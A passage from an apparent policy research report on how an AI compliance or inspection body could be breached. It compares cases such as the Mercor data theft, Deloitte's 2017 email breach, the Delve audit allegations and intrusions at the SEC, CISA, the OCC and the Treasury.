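David Lindner, chief information security officer of the security company Contrast Security, made a stronger claim. After the Mythos story broke, he told Fortune that if a random group on Discord could get into the model, China already had. The reasoning is that a strong attacker can do whatever a weak one can. This is reasonable as a warning, but a member of the Discord group had a contractor's access, which an intelligence service doesn't automatically have. Lindner offered no evidence that China had got in.

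The closest hint of state involvement comes from an attack on a different victim. At the end of March, a suspected North Korean group tampered with Axios, another widely used piece of free software. Hartman notes that the group had obtained a publishing credential of the type TeamPCP had been collecting, at a time when the material TeamPCP had gathered was circulating among criminals. Nobody has established where the credential came from. Even if it came from TeamPCP, this would show a state benefiting from the wider campaign rather than from Mercor's files.

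No public evidence shows that any state obtained the Mercor data or used it to train a model. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would probably see much the same thing if a state had done so. A gang like Lapsus$ has to advertise what it stole to make money from it, but an intelligence service that bought a copy through a middleman would keep quiet. A developer that trained on the data would also keep quiet, and its models would just get somewhat better at law or medicine. The claim that the theft gave China valuable data is best treated as a reasonable but unproven worry.

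### The lawful route

Chinese developers can also get help from Mercor by paying for it. In August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. The figure is uncertain because, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs in the business, who based it on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that the figure also covers data labelling in general, so it doesn't show how much is spent on more advanced products, such as the simulated environments in which models practise tasks.

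Roko's Basilisk puts the Chinese share of Mercor's revenue at about 2% in the second quarter of 2026. If Mercor earned at least half of its first-half revenue in that quarter, as its rapid growth suggests, that share would be at least $6 million. Another American company, AfterQuery, reportedly has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, so Mercor is far from the largest seller. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and win more customers there, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

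By early December the founders of two other data companies, Micro1 and Scale AI, were publicly criticising Mercor over its Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had such clients but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue, and denied that the company was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The 1% and the earlier 2% may refer to different periods. Micro1 competes with Mercor for the same work, which is a reason to treat its criticism with some care. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* summarises the quarrel in Russian from a Forbes report.

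There is no public evidence that Mercor has sold OpenAI's data to a Chinese developer, which is different from making new data for one. The harder problem, which Charnock and colleagues raise about evaluators, is that people who have spent a year learning what one developer considers a good legal answer can't entirely forget it when they start on the next customer's project. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or setting off an alarm.

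A Chinese developer that can hire the same company on the open market to produce new data to its own specification has less need for old, stolen data made for someone else. It could less easily order an account of how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models, which is also the part of the stolen material that outsiders know least about.

A compliance body would have more trouble than Mercor avoiding the problem of having both American and Chinese clients. Mercor could stop serving Chinese developers and lose a percent or two of its revenue. A body meant to let American and Chinese developers trust one another's promises would have to work with both, and would probably need staff whom both accept.

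### How far the comparison goes

Some of Mercor's weaknesses came from being a commercial supplier. It was growing very fast, and its recruiting required it to collect interviews and identity documents from an enormous number of people. An inspectorate would have far fewer people to manage. It would also have less reason to keep material on its own systems, because it needs to read a developer's records but doesn't have to build anything from them.

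In other ways, an inspectorate would be a more tempting target than Mercor. Mercor knew about training data, mostly the part that developers chose to send out. It had no particular reason to see a developer's security plans or known weaknesses, which an inspectorate might hold. Even if only a few of those files were stolen, the theft would be harder to describe as very limited.

The attackers also differed from those a compliance body has most reason to fear. TeamPCP went after many organizations, and Lapsus$ announced its success within a week. A state attacker might have stayed for months without telling anyone, and Mercor's customers would then have had no reason to pause anything. As far as anyone has reported, the intruders stole data but did not alter any. Mercor issues no verdicts on its customers, so the breach doesn't show what happens when someone tries to forge one.

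Developers send Mercor instructions to get a product back, and they can withhold whatever the contractors don't need. An auditor's clients have much less choice about what to hand over, since the auditor's job is to check what they might prefer to hide. Accounting firms have audited clients this way for more than a century, and intruders have accessed the email of at least one of the largest.

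## The breach at Deloitte and the security of audit and certification firms

Deloitte is one of the "big four" accounting firms, which together audit most of the world's largest companies. It also sells advice on tax, business and cybersecurity. In September 2017 it confirmed that an intruder had got into its email. *Deloitte hit by cyber-attack revealing clients’ secret emails* (Hopkins, 2017) reports that the firm discovered the breach in March of that year, when the intruder may already have had access for about five months.

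The intruder used an administrator's account for the firm's global email system. The account needed only a password, with no second login step such as a code from a phone. Dark Reading (2017) noted that Deloitte recommended the second step to its own clients. *Sources say Deloitte cyberattack may have impacted US government* (Tannam, 2017) reports a statement in which Deloitte said it had been introducing the step when the attack came, and had since finished introducing it and tightened its control of powerful accounts. Anyone who already had the password would have needed very little skill to log in, although Hopkins calls the hack sophisticated.

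### Why one email system exposed so many clients

Deloitte kept the email of its 244,000 staff on a single Microsoft cloud service. Its clients included banks, drug companies, media groups and US government departments, and Hopkins reports that the system held material from all these sectors. According to The Paypers, the intruder could have reached data including usernames, passwords, health information and diagrams of clients' computer networks. Some emails had attachments with sensitive security and design details.

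An accounting firm can work for two competing banks because it gives each one its own team and forbids the teams from sharing what they learn. These rules don't restrict an administrator's account that can open everyone's mailbox, so an attacker with that account's password could read both teams' email. The "clean teams" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits would have the same weakness if they all used one email system.

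Email also tends to accumulate sensitive material without anyone planning it. An auditor who asks a client one question about its network may get a full diagram in reply, and the diagram stays in the mailbox long after the auditor has finished with it. A compliance body could keep developers' documents in a secure room and still have the most sensitive parts in its inspectors' email.

### Six clients or 350

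Deloitte said the breach had "impacted" six clients. According to Fortune's *Here's How Many Deloitte Clients Were Impacted by Hacking* (2017), the Guardian reported in October 2017 that the server held emails of about 350 clients, including US government agencies and large corporations. The Guardian's *Deloitte hack hit server containing emails from across US government* (2017) adds that the newspaper had the names of more than 30 large companies whose data was vulnerable. Deloitte didn't deny that these clients had information in the system, but said that none of them had been affected and that the attacker had targeted only a small fraction of the stored messages. The Guardian's sources disputed this.

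The two numbers measure different things. Deloitte counted clients whose information it believed the attacker had accessed, while the Guardian counted clients whose emails the attacker could have read. Both could be correct, but the smaller number depends on how well Deloitte could reconstruct what the intruder did over several months. Deloitte said its review had given it a precise understanding of this, according to The Irish Times' *Deloitte says ‘very few’ clients affected by cyber attack*. A source for Krebs on Security's *Source* (2017) described a much wider compromise, covering every administrator account and the whole email system. Fortune (2017) quotes the same source as saying that investigators had traced several gigabytes to a server in Britain and that the firm didn't know the total.

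The public evidence doesn't settle who was right, and the 2017 reports didn't identify the intruder. Deloitte says it told the authorities and the affected clients as soon as it knew. Most of the other clients presumably found out from the newspapers, six months after Deloitte did. They would have had reason to want the larger number much earlier, because a client whose network diagram might have been stolen has to decide what to change before anyone can be sure. Rival AI developers would probably want the same from a compliance body, and would be less willing than Deloitte's clients to take its word that they were unaffected.

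### The MOVEit thefts

In May 2023 a criminal gang called Clop exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a product for sending confidential files between organisations. The attack hit more than 2,700 organisations and exposed the personal data of about 93 million people, according to Wikipedia's *2023 MOVEit data breach*. The gang listed three of the big four accounting firms as victims.

The Clop gang claimed to have 121 gigabytes of data from PwC and 3 gigabytes from EY, SC Media reported. Cyber Security Hub's *PwC and EY impacted by MOVEit cyber attack* also lists EY as a victim. PwC confirmed that the gang had obtained files belonging to a small number of its clients, but said its own network was not compromised, according to CRN's *PwC*. The gang then put PwC data on the open web, Cyber Daily reported. Deloitte denied that the gang had any of its clients' data, according to ITPro's *Deloitte denies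 Cl0p data breach impacted client data*.

PwC seems to have suffered less than Deloitte did in 2017, mainly because the thieves could take only what PwC had put through MOVEit, which it used for a limited number of clients. Mercor gave much the same reason for its customers' small losses. But the files in a transfer service may well be more sensitive than the average email, since people tend to use one for documents they don't want to email.

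Two competitors that had deliberately hired different auditors, one PwC and the other EY, could both have lost files through the same flaw. Hiring different auditors doesn't fully separate the competitors' risks if both auditors buy the same software.

### Vanta and the wrong customers' data

Accounting firms also check their clients' security. In the United States, the most common result is a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's opinion on a company's security measures. The company describes its systems and lists its controls, such as cutting off an employee's access on their last day, and the auditor tests those controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Certification firms check companies against ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

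Gathering the evidence is tedious, so a newer kind of company sells software that connects to a customer's systems and continuously collects records for the auditor. Vanta, one of the largest sellers, has more than 10,000 customers and so holds a great deal of information about how they protect themselves.

In May 2025 Vanta's software began putting some customers' data into other customers' accounts. *Root Cause Analysis (RCA) of Product Bug (Inc-868)* (Epling, 2025) traces the error to a change that Vanta's engineers made to speed up the process. Records from certain outside tools carried an identifying number, and the software also checked which customer each record belonged to. The engineers removed the customer check because they believed that no two records could have the same number, but the numbers were unique only within one customer's installation of a tool. When an incoming record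 had the same number as one that a different customer had deleted but Vanta still kept in its database, the software could write the new data into the wrong customer's account.

Vanta's tests and code review missed the mistake. Four days later a customer noticed unfamiliar data and told the company, which reversed the change the next morning. The fault affected fewer than 4% of customers. SC Media's *Vulnerability leaks Vanta customer info* puts the total at over 10,000, so perhaps a few hundred were affected. The exposed data could include employees' training records, details of their devices, the tools they could use and known vulnerabilities. It didn't include passwords or keys. Vanta promised stronger separation in the database and an outside review of its code.

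Vanta called the incident "not security related" and stressed that nobody had broken in. An AI compliance body could hardly describe the same fault that way, because its few clients would all be competitors, and a misdirected file would reach one of the organisations best able to use it. The fault also corrupted records, since one company's evidence turned up in another's compliance monitoring. In an AI inspection, that could mean judging one developer on a rival's test results. The numbers could match in this way only because Vanta's database kept records that customers had deleted.

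### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a Vanta competitor founded in 2023, promised to get companies certified in days. In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred of its customers to say that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports open to the public. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied that human error had made a document public and that it contained "high level customer information and links to draft audit reports". He said no outsider had got into Delve's platform or databases.

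An anonymous customer, deepdelver (2026), reproduces that reply in *Delve* and disputes it, saying that the draft reports themselves were also open and contained signatures, personal information and diagrams of customers' systems. Delve has admitted exposing the links, but the claim about the reports comes from deepdelver, who also published a copy of the files.

The larger allegation is that the audits were fake. Deepdelver says Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Deepdelver also says Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and passed the results to firms that signed without checking. Of 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 had nearly identical boilerplate. All 259 Type II reports had the same conclusion about security incidents, with the same word missing. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern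 Compliance* (2026) also summarises an allegation that conclusions existed before the period under review had ended.

Delve denies faking anything. According to The American Bazaar, it first responded that it only supplies software, that independent auditors do the auditing, and that its templates are a starting point like those of other companies. Kaushik later called the posts a smear campaign built on invented claims and selected screenshots in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, but also wrote that Delve had fallen short of its own standard. The company dropped some audit firms, stopped automating anything that touched the auditors' work and offered customers free new audits.

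Templates could explain why hundreds of companies described their security in the same words. They explain less well why hundreds of auditors' conclusions had the same typing error, because an auditor is supposed to write those after looking at the evidence. In Delve's favour, the leaked files were drafts, which an auditor could in principle have corrected before signing. Even if no one had examined the customers' networks, the drafts could have held accurate diagrams of them, so the leak could still have exposed real secrets.

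Kaushik also gave a new explanation of the leak, saying that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied internal data, including the audit spreadsheet. This differs slightly from what Kaushik had told customers at New Year, though both could be true if the attacker found a document that someone had carelessly left open. If the new explanation is true, paying clients are another group of potential intruders. Every developer that a compliance body inspected would have an account or contact there and a strong interest in the other developers' files.

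### What a certificate shows about a state attacker

LiteLLM, the software through which intruders reached Mercor, advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate. Delve had handled that certification, according to TechInformed. Later events make it harder to blame the certificates' failure on Delve, even for someone who suspects its work.

Six days after the March attack, LiteLLM announced that it would start again with Vanta and find independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced the new report on 8 September. The second attack on LiteLLM's releases came six weeks later, on 21 October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that in May the company had accidentally published a master key to one of its internal tools. Staff noticed and removed the file but never cancelled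 the key. The attacker used it to take control of LiteLLM's code, and users downloaded the resulting package about 49,000 times. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the same route from the key through three stolen access tokens.

So the key still worked on the day LiteLLM published its new report. Nobody has accused the new auditor of cheating, and an honest auditor could easily have missed the key. SOC 2 auditors test the controls a company lists, usually by sampling. They don't search for every way in, as an attacker would.

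An audit may also miss a spy who stays hidden. Deepdelver explains that auditors can't properly test some controls unless something triggers them. If a company reports no security incidents, the auditor notes that its incident response could not be tested. A company with an undetected intruder would also report no incidents, in good faith, and could get the same clean report. Deloitte would have been in this position for about five months.

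Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 specifies how strong an attacker the defences should stop, as RAND's scale does. Budgets and timescales give some idea of the difference. Sacra's *Vanta at $220M/year* puts Vanta's minimum price at $10,000 to $15,000 for one standard, with a result in about 60 days, while RAND's intelligence operation has $10 million and a full year. Deepdelver says Delve lowered its price to $6,000 for both standards and a promised 200 hours of simulated attack, which leaves at most $30 an hour for the simulated attack.

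The certificates still have some value, because auditors routinely check that administrators use a second login step, and a competent check might have caught Deloitte's weak account. It would be alarming if a compliance body couldn't get a SOC 2 report, but a body that had one would still need to meet a much stricter standard before anyone relied on it to withstand espionage by a state.

### Which firms lost clients

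No client is publicly known to have left Deloitte over the 2017 breach, or PwC or EY over MOVEit, though some may have left quietly. Deloitte's revenue was $38.8 billion in the financial year before the news broke, so losing all six of the clients it counted as affected might barely have shown in its accounts. Vanta seems to have done well despite its fault. Sacra estimates that its annual revenue reached $220 million by July 2025, up from $152 million in 2024, although most of that growth probably came before the fault.

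Context AI told TechCrunch that it had left Delve for Vanta after the reporting in March (*Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*). Lovable, which makes AI coding software, also left Delve, as did LiteLLM, though its own breach gave it a second reason to switch. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, removed the company from its programme, according to The Tech (2026). Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* describes the scandal as a source of new business for Vanta, which had exposed customers' data to other customers less than a year earlier.

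Context AI left Delve after the claims of fake audits in March, not after the exposed spreadsheet in December. Deepdelver's company had stopped relying on Delve before the March post, but its main complaint was that it had lost sales because it couldn't honestly answer buyers' questions about its security. These few cases suggest that customers who buy a certificate mostly want other people to believe it, and can forgive a leak more easily than a report that nobody trusts. Delve's customers could also switch to another provider, whereas a very large company has only a few accounting firms to choose from, and companies that have to file confidential documents with a regulator can't switch at all. Commercial pressure therefore seems to protect the credibility of an auditor's verdicts better than it protects clients' secrets, and may do little to make a firm pay for defences against a spy whom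 clients would never notice.

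## Breaches of US regulators holding companies' confidential filings

The law requires a company to keep giving a regulator confidential documents even after a breach there exposes the company's files, and the same office often collects such documents from its competitors. A compliance body that AI developers were legally required to use would be in much the same position, so regulators are a closer comparison in this respect than accounting firms.

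Since 2016, intruders have breached at least four US agencies that hold companies' confidential filings. They include the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees companies with publicly traded shares; CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, which ran a programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists; and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC is part of the Treasury Department, which was breached separately and whose work includes sanctions and the review of foreign investments.

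| Agency | Material at risk | Time inside | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, 2016 | Unpublished earnings results | Up to five months | A criminal hacker working with traders |
| CISA, 2024 | Chemical plants' security plans | About three days | Unknown |
| OCC, 2023 to 2025 | Bank supervisors' email | About 21 months | Unknown |
| Treasury, 2024 | Files on sanctions and foreign investment | Unclear | Chinese state hackers, according to the US government |

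### Earnings results from the SEC

Public companies file their accounts and announcements through EDGAR, the SEC's electronic filing system. Nearly everything in EDGAR is public, but it also held some companies' unpublished quarterly results. Companies could send a test filing first to check that the system would process the real one, and some put their actual results in the test.

In January 2019, the SEC (2019) alleged that Oleksandr Ieremenko, a Ukrainian hacker, had found these files in 2016. He allegedly got around identity checks, copied test filings from the SEC's servers and passed them to traders, who had a short time to trade before each company announced its results. Between May and October 2016 they traded ahead of at least 157 earnings releases and made at least $4.1 million, or about $26,000 per release, according to the charges. The SEC charged Ieremenko, six individual traders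 in California, Ukraine and Russia, and two companies. Some of the traders paid Ieremenko a share of their profits, according to a Reuters story reposted in *U.S. authorities charge several people in SEC hacking scheme* (Dissent, 2019).

Ieremenko and some of the same traders had earlier stolen unpublished press releases from newswires, the services that distribute companies' announcements, and the SEC had charged him over those thefts in 2015. They brought in more than $100 million, according to SecurityWeek. EDGAR seems to have been his second choice. The same earnings results passed through several organisations before publication, and he needed access to only one. A compliance body could likewise attract thieves with no interest in the body itself, if it held the kind of information they had previously stolen elsewhere.

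The SEC detected the intrusion in 2016 but did not reveal it until September 2017, long after the traders had finished. Secrets of this kind lose nearly all their value when the company makes its announcement, so a thief needs access at the right time and must keep returning for new material. An AI compliance body's draft verdicts would lose their value similarly quickly, so telling a listed developer about a leak a year later would help it little.

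SEC staff identified the traders by analysing suspicious trades and finding that they had information from EDGAR in common. People who steal information for profit usually have to use it, which leaves evidence. The SEC had less success in punishing the traders. Two settled in April 2020, according to the SEC's *Foreign National and American Trader Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020), and another two traders and a company settled that November. In July 2021, the SEC reported, a court entered a default judgment against Ieremenko and one Russian trader, as courts do when defendants don't respond to a case.

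The companies and the SEC could easily have avoided the EDGAR theft. Invented numbers work just as well for testing whether a filing will go through, but the companies sent real ones, probably because it was less trouble, and the SEC's system accepted and stored them. A compliance body could similarly end up with more confidential information than it asked for.

### Chemical plants' security plans

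CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool was an online system for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal programme. Any site with more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals had to report them through the tool. The sites that the programme covered then had to send much more. A letter from CISA (2024) to the companies lists what the tool held:

- surveys of which chemicals a site had, how it stored them and how the site was laid out
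- assessments of the site's vulnerabilities, which could mention poor training or a lack of resources
- plans describing the security measures already in place and those still to come
- personal details of employees and visitors, for checks against the government's terrorist watchlist

These documents would be extremely useful to someone planning to attack a chemical plant. They are also similar to what an AI inspectorate would collect if it checked developers' promises about security, including a list of people with access to the most sensitive areas, which a spy could use to decide whom to bribe.

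On 23 January 2024, an intruder got into an Ivanti device that gave users remote access to a CISA tool. The intruder installed a webshell, a small program for running commands remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed on 26 January and took the system offline. It has not publicly said who was responsible.

CISA's investigation found no evidence that any data had left the system or that the intruder had got past the Ivanti device. This doesn't rule out theft, since a careful intruder tries to leave no traces. But CISA had encrypted all the information in the tool and kept the keys where someone with the intruder's kind of access could not see them, so copied files would have been useless without a further break-in. CISA still advised account holders to change any passwords they had also used elsewhere.

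This was probably the least harmful of the four break-ins, though CISA did not handle all of it well. It wrote to the companies on 20 June, almost five months after it found the intruder. At one point in the letter, CISA called the episode an "attempted intrusion", which understates it, because someone used a back door on a government device for two days.

Notifying the people screened against the watchlist was harder still. Their details could include aliases and passport numbers, according to a separate letter from CISA (2024) to those individuals. The law had not authorised CISA to collect their addresses, so it could not contact most of them and had to ask the companies to pass the message on, which the companies were free to refuse. Collecting less information usually makes a breach less serious, but in this case it also kept CISA from warning most of these people directly.

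The programme's legal authority had lapsed in July 2023, six months before the break-in. CISA could no longer run the programme or require plants to submit anything, but the tool still held security documents that companies had sent since June 2007.

There are reasonable explanations for keeping the archive. Congress might have revived the programme, and companies would not have wanted to fill in every form again. Federal agencies also can't destroy records at will. But none of this required keeping the archive on a system connected to the internet. CISA could have moved it offline and restored it if Congress acted.

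Some of the older documents had presumably lost their value to an attacker, because a plant may have replaced its cameras and guards several times since 2007. But its storage tanks are probably in the same place, and people's dates of birth don't change. AI developers' secrets would also lose their value at different rates. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards may be worthless a week after the developer fixes the flaw, while the layout of a data centre could be useful to a spy for a decade. A single deletion date would therefore not suit everything, though any date would have been better than none once the chemical programme had ended.

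### The bank supervisors' email

The OCC regulates more than 1,000 banks with combined assets of over $16 trillion, according to Sagalow (2025). Its examiners request many documents. In a letter published in June 2025, the securities-industry association SIFMA and three other finance-industry trade groups said bank staff reported an average of 100 requests before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it (SIFMA, 2025). About a quarter of the requests made during examinations duplicated those from other agencies. Banks sent many of their replies by email.

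In May 2023 an intruder took over a service account (a login for software rather than a person) in the OCC's Microsoft email system. The account had administrator powers and could open other people's mailboxes. It had no second login step, according to Osterman Research's *Identity security weaknesses at The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025). Deloitte had lost control of its email in almost the same way more than six years before the OCC discovered its own breach.

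The intruder had access to email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) for about 21 months. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) reports that the breach covered about 103 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails, based on a draft letter to Congress and people familiar with the matter. The accounts included those of senior deputy comptrollers and staff who supervise international banking. The OCC learned of the breach from a Microsoft security team, which noticed unusual activity and told the agency on 11 February 2025. The OCC disabled the account the intruder was using the next day.

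The OCC's description of the damage became more serious over the following weeks. On 26 February, the OCC (2025) told the public that "a limited number" of accounts were affected and that it saw no sign of any effect on the financial sector. On 8 April, the OCC (2025) notified Congress of a major incident involving "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition. Rodney Hood, the agency's acting head, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for any missed internal findings. His mention of missed findings suggests that someone at the OCC may have reported the weakness before.

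In a letter to the banks' chief executives on 14 April, Hood confirmed that the intruder had seen information that banks had provided for supervision (OCC, 2025). Two outside security firms had found no sign that the intruder had moved from email into the agency's other systems. The OCC was still reviewing the contents of the compromised messages. In the meantime, it offered banks the email domains that appeared in them, so that each bank could check its own correspondence and work out what it might have lost.

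The emails stolen from the OCC could include very sensitive information. Banks regularly give the OCC reports on their cyber defences and assessments of their weaknesses, according to Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*. They also share the contents of National Security Letters, which the government uses to secretly demand information for terrorism and espionage investigations. These letters can name the people being investigated. A foreign intelligence service that found one might learn which of its agents the FBI was watching, and would probably care more about that than about any bank. Nobody has publicly established that the stolen emails contained such letters or details of banks' defences. As of mid-April, the OCC had not told the banks whether they did.

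Lisa Sotto, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Sagalow that she would have expected the OCC to move some of this material to a safer archive, though she acknowledged that this is difficult when people do so much of their work by email. The OCC had separate systems for receiving banks' files and asked investigators to check those too, but even a secure system doesn't protect documents that people send by email instead.

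### The Treasury break-in and the attackers' motives

The Treasury discovered its breach two months before the OCC discovered its own. On 8 December 2024, the software supplier BeyondTrust warned the department that hackers had stolen a key to a cloud service BeyondTrust used for remote support, according to OPB's *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (2024). Engadget's *China-linked hackers accessed over 400 US Treasury computers, including Janet Yellen's* reports that the hackers got into more than 400 computers and over 3,000 files, including material on sanctions and foreign investment. They opened fewer than 50 files on the Treasury secretary's own machine, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen’s Computer in Treasury Breach*. They did not reach the department's email or classified systems.

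Chinese hackers seem to have reached the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks and has broad powers to block Chinese ones. Three unnamed US officials told CNN's Lyngaas that the hackers had breached CFIUS as part of a wider intrusion, but access to its systems doesn't prove that they copied companies' filings. CFIUS is still an unusually good comparison for an AI compliance body, because companies give it confidential details of planned deals and a foreign government has a direct interest in its decisions. A spy could learn from its files what the companies are planning and what worries US officials about those plans.

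In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai, over the breach of its systems. Willkie's *OFAC sanctions PRC-based actors for compromising networks of government and private entities* (2025) summarises the announcement by the US sanctions office, which said Yin is affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. China called the accusations over the breach groundless.

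Of the four break-ins, only the one at the SEC has a clear motive, which was money. The motive at the Treasury is reasonably clear, because the choice of computers points to an interest in American policy. The CISA intruder was there too briefly to reveal a motive. They may have wanted the chemical files, or they may have been breaking into any organisation with a vulnerable Ivanti device, much as TeamPCP collected passwords first and checked whose they were afterwards.

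The OCC intruders read quietly for 21 months, which looks more like spying than crime, because a gang that wanted a ransom would probably have made itself known. But insider traders would also have reason to keep quiet, as Ieremenko's customers did, since advance knowledge that a regulator was worried about a bank would be worth a lot to someone trading its shares. Bloomberg reported at the time that the culprit was unknown, and it was unclear whether the OCC and Treasury break-ins were connected.

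The distinction between theft for profit and espionage may matter less than it seems. When the US government unsealed charges against Yin in March 2025, it also charged Zhou Shuai, whom the US Treasury describes as a broker who has sold stolen data and access to hacked networks since at least 2018. Yin had acquired some of that data. If the Treasury's account is right, files stolen from a company purely for money can still end up with a state-backed hacker. A compliance body that prepared only for criminals, because no government had yet shown an interest in it, could still lose its files to a government that bought them from the criminals.

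### Banks cut back what they send

Within a week of the OCC's notice to Congress, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) had stopped sharing information electronically with the OCC, Robertson and colleagues reported. Bank of America did the same, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Banking Dive. The three banks, among the biggest in the country, thought using their supervisor's systems was unsafe.

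Citigroup carried on as before. One of Banking Dive's sources said the bank had not usually emailed classified information anyway. Another possible reason, which Robertson and colleagues mention, is that Citigroup was under an OCC consent order and so was supervised more tightly than its peers. A bank in that position might well hesitate to annoy the regulator that decides when the order ends. If so, the OCC lost cooperation from the banks over which it had the least immediate leverage.

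There is no public evidence that the OCC missed a problem at a bank because of the banks' pause in sending it documents electronically. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called the pause "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority", but that seems too strong. The OCC has examiners working inside large banks, and it said they could still see what they needed. Banks could also still deliver documents in other ways, including on paper and flash drives, though these are slow.

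However, firms were still working to reconnect when the trade groups wrote their letter on 9 June, two months after the news broke. The OCC had given them independent assurances about certain systems. The trade groups replied that making banks reconnect before they were satisfied could force them to break their own policies on risky outside parties. Bank regulators, including the OCC, expect banks to manage this kind of risk, so the OCC was arguing against caution that it would normally have praised.

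The OCC's slow communication made matters worse. Some banks learned the extent of the breach only when Bloomberg reported it. According to the trade groups, some local examiners still expected banks to send sensitive files through the usual channels while headquarters was dealing with the investigation. A bank could reasonably hesitate to send them.

An AI compliance body could suffer much more from a similar pause. The OCC can supervise one bank properly even if another is uncooperative. But rival developers who have agreed to hold back their models each keep that promise on the understanding that the body is checking the others. If one developer stopped sending records after a breach, the rest would have to decide whether it was protecting its secrets or hiding something, and no inspector could tell them. A developer that wanted to break the agreement would also have a respectable excuse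 to stop sending records.

A government that just wanted an agreement between foreign developers to collapse might only need to break into the compliance body and publicize the breach, even if it took nothing valuable. Forging a verdict is harder, and the forgery has to survive scrutiny.

### What the regulators changed afterwards

In July 2026 the three main federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC (which insures bank deposits), promised to take fewer sensitive documents away from the banks they examine. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) applies to "highly sensitive information", such as network diagrams, the detailed results of simulated attacks on a bank's systems, and succession plans. Banks can say which documents they think belong in this category. Examiners then discuss this with the bank and consider reading the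 documents on site, viewing them on the bank's systems, or accepting a redacted version or a summary. They can still take a copy if their superiors agree that the official record needs one.

The regulators also promised to tell banks about a breach within 72 hours. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that nobody can enforce this promise, whereas a binding rule gives banks 36 hours to report a serious breach of their own. The 72 hours begin only once the agency has reason to believe that a breach occurred and has worked out which banks it affected. Two months after shutting the intruder out, the OCC was still reading the stolen messages to identify the affected banks, so on a literal reading the 72 hours would not yet have begun. Like Deloitte's clients, the banks would have benefited more from an early warning, even one that admitted how little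 the OCC knew.

Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association called the new approach "meaningful progress", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). But the banks still had reason to be suspicious. The same year, the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported on OASIS, the platform where examiners record their supervision of the largest financial institutions. Users had more access to sensitive information than their assignments seemed to justify, according to CIGFO's *Annual Report of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight* (2026). This broke the Fed's own policy and meant that a thief with one examiner's login might have been able to read about banks the examiner was not assigned to.

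The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also had this problem. It suffered a breach in 2023, and a 2025 report by the same inspector general, cited in the trade groups' letter, found that it still did not properly limit who could see confidential information about the companies it supervises. The letter also says that regulators had not carried out data-protection recommendations they helped write in 2022, after an earlier wave of break-ins. The trade groups are not neutral, but the inspector general has no obvious reason to side with the banks.

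SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (July 2026) goes further than the regulators did, and cites the OCC and Treasury break-ins as the reason for changing how banks share data with regulators. It mainly recommends that examiners normally view sensitive documents on systems the bank controls, which would record who had viewed what and restrict downloading and copying. The sensitive documents it lists include banks' own AI models and the records of how they tested them.

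This arrangement seems worthwhile for both sides, because the examiner sees the real document and an intruder in the regulator's email finds much less. However, a bank that controls the viewing system can see which pages an examiner spends time on, and might guess where the examination is heading. An AI developer under inspection could do the same. Examiners also need some lasting record of what they saw, in case the bank later changes the document or disputes their findings.

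Other recommendations in the paper would give examiners less information. It recommends that banks discuss planned mergers only orally, or with extra protection such as summaries for a smaller group of examiners. It argues that the harm from leaked succession plans outweighs any examiner's need to see them. It says the most sensitive security material, including the results of simulated attacks and detailed network diagrams, "should not be shared externally". Some firms already decline to hand over certain files.

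It is hard to tell how much of this is about security. Banks have long had reasons to want less intrusive examinations, and the trade groups' 2025 letter used the OCC breach to argue for fewer and more consolidated ones, along with better protection of data. Both aims could be sincere, and fewer duplicate requests would leave fewer copies to steal. But the results of a simulated attack are among the best evidence an examiner can get about whether a bank's defences work. With only an oral summary, the examiner has to trust the bank's account of its own weaknesses. An AI inspector in that position would have only the lowest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe.

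## The 2020 theft of vaccine makers' files from the European Medicines Agency

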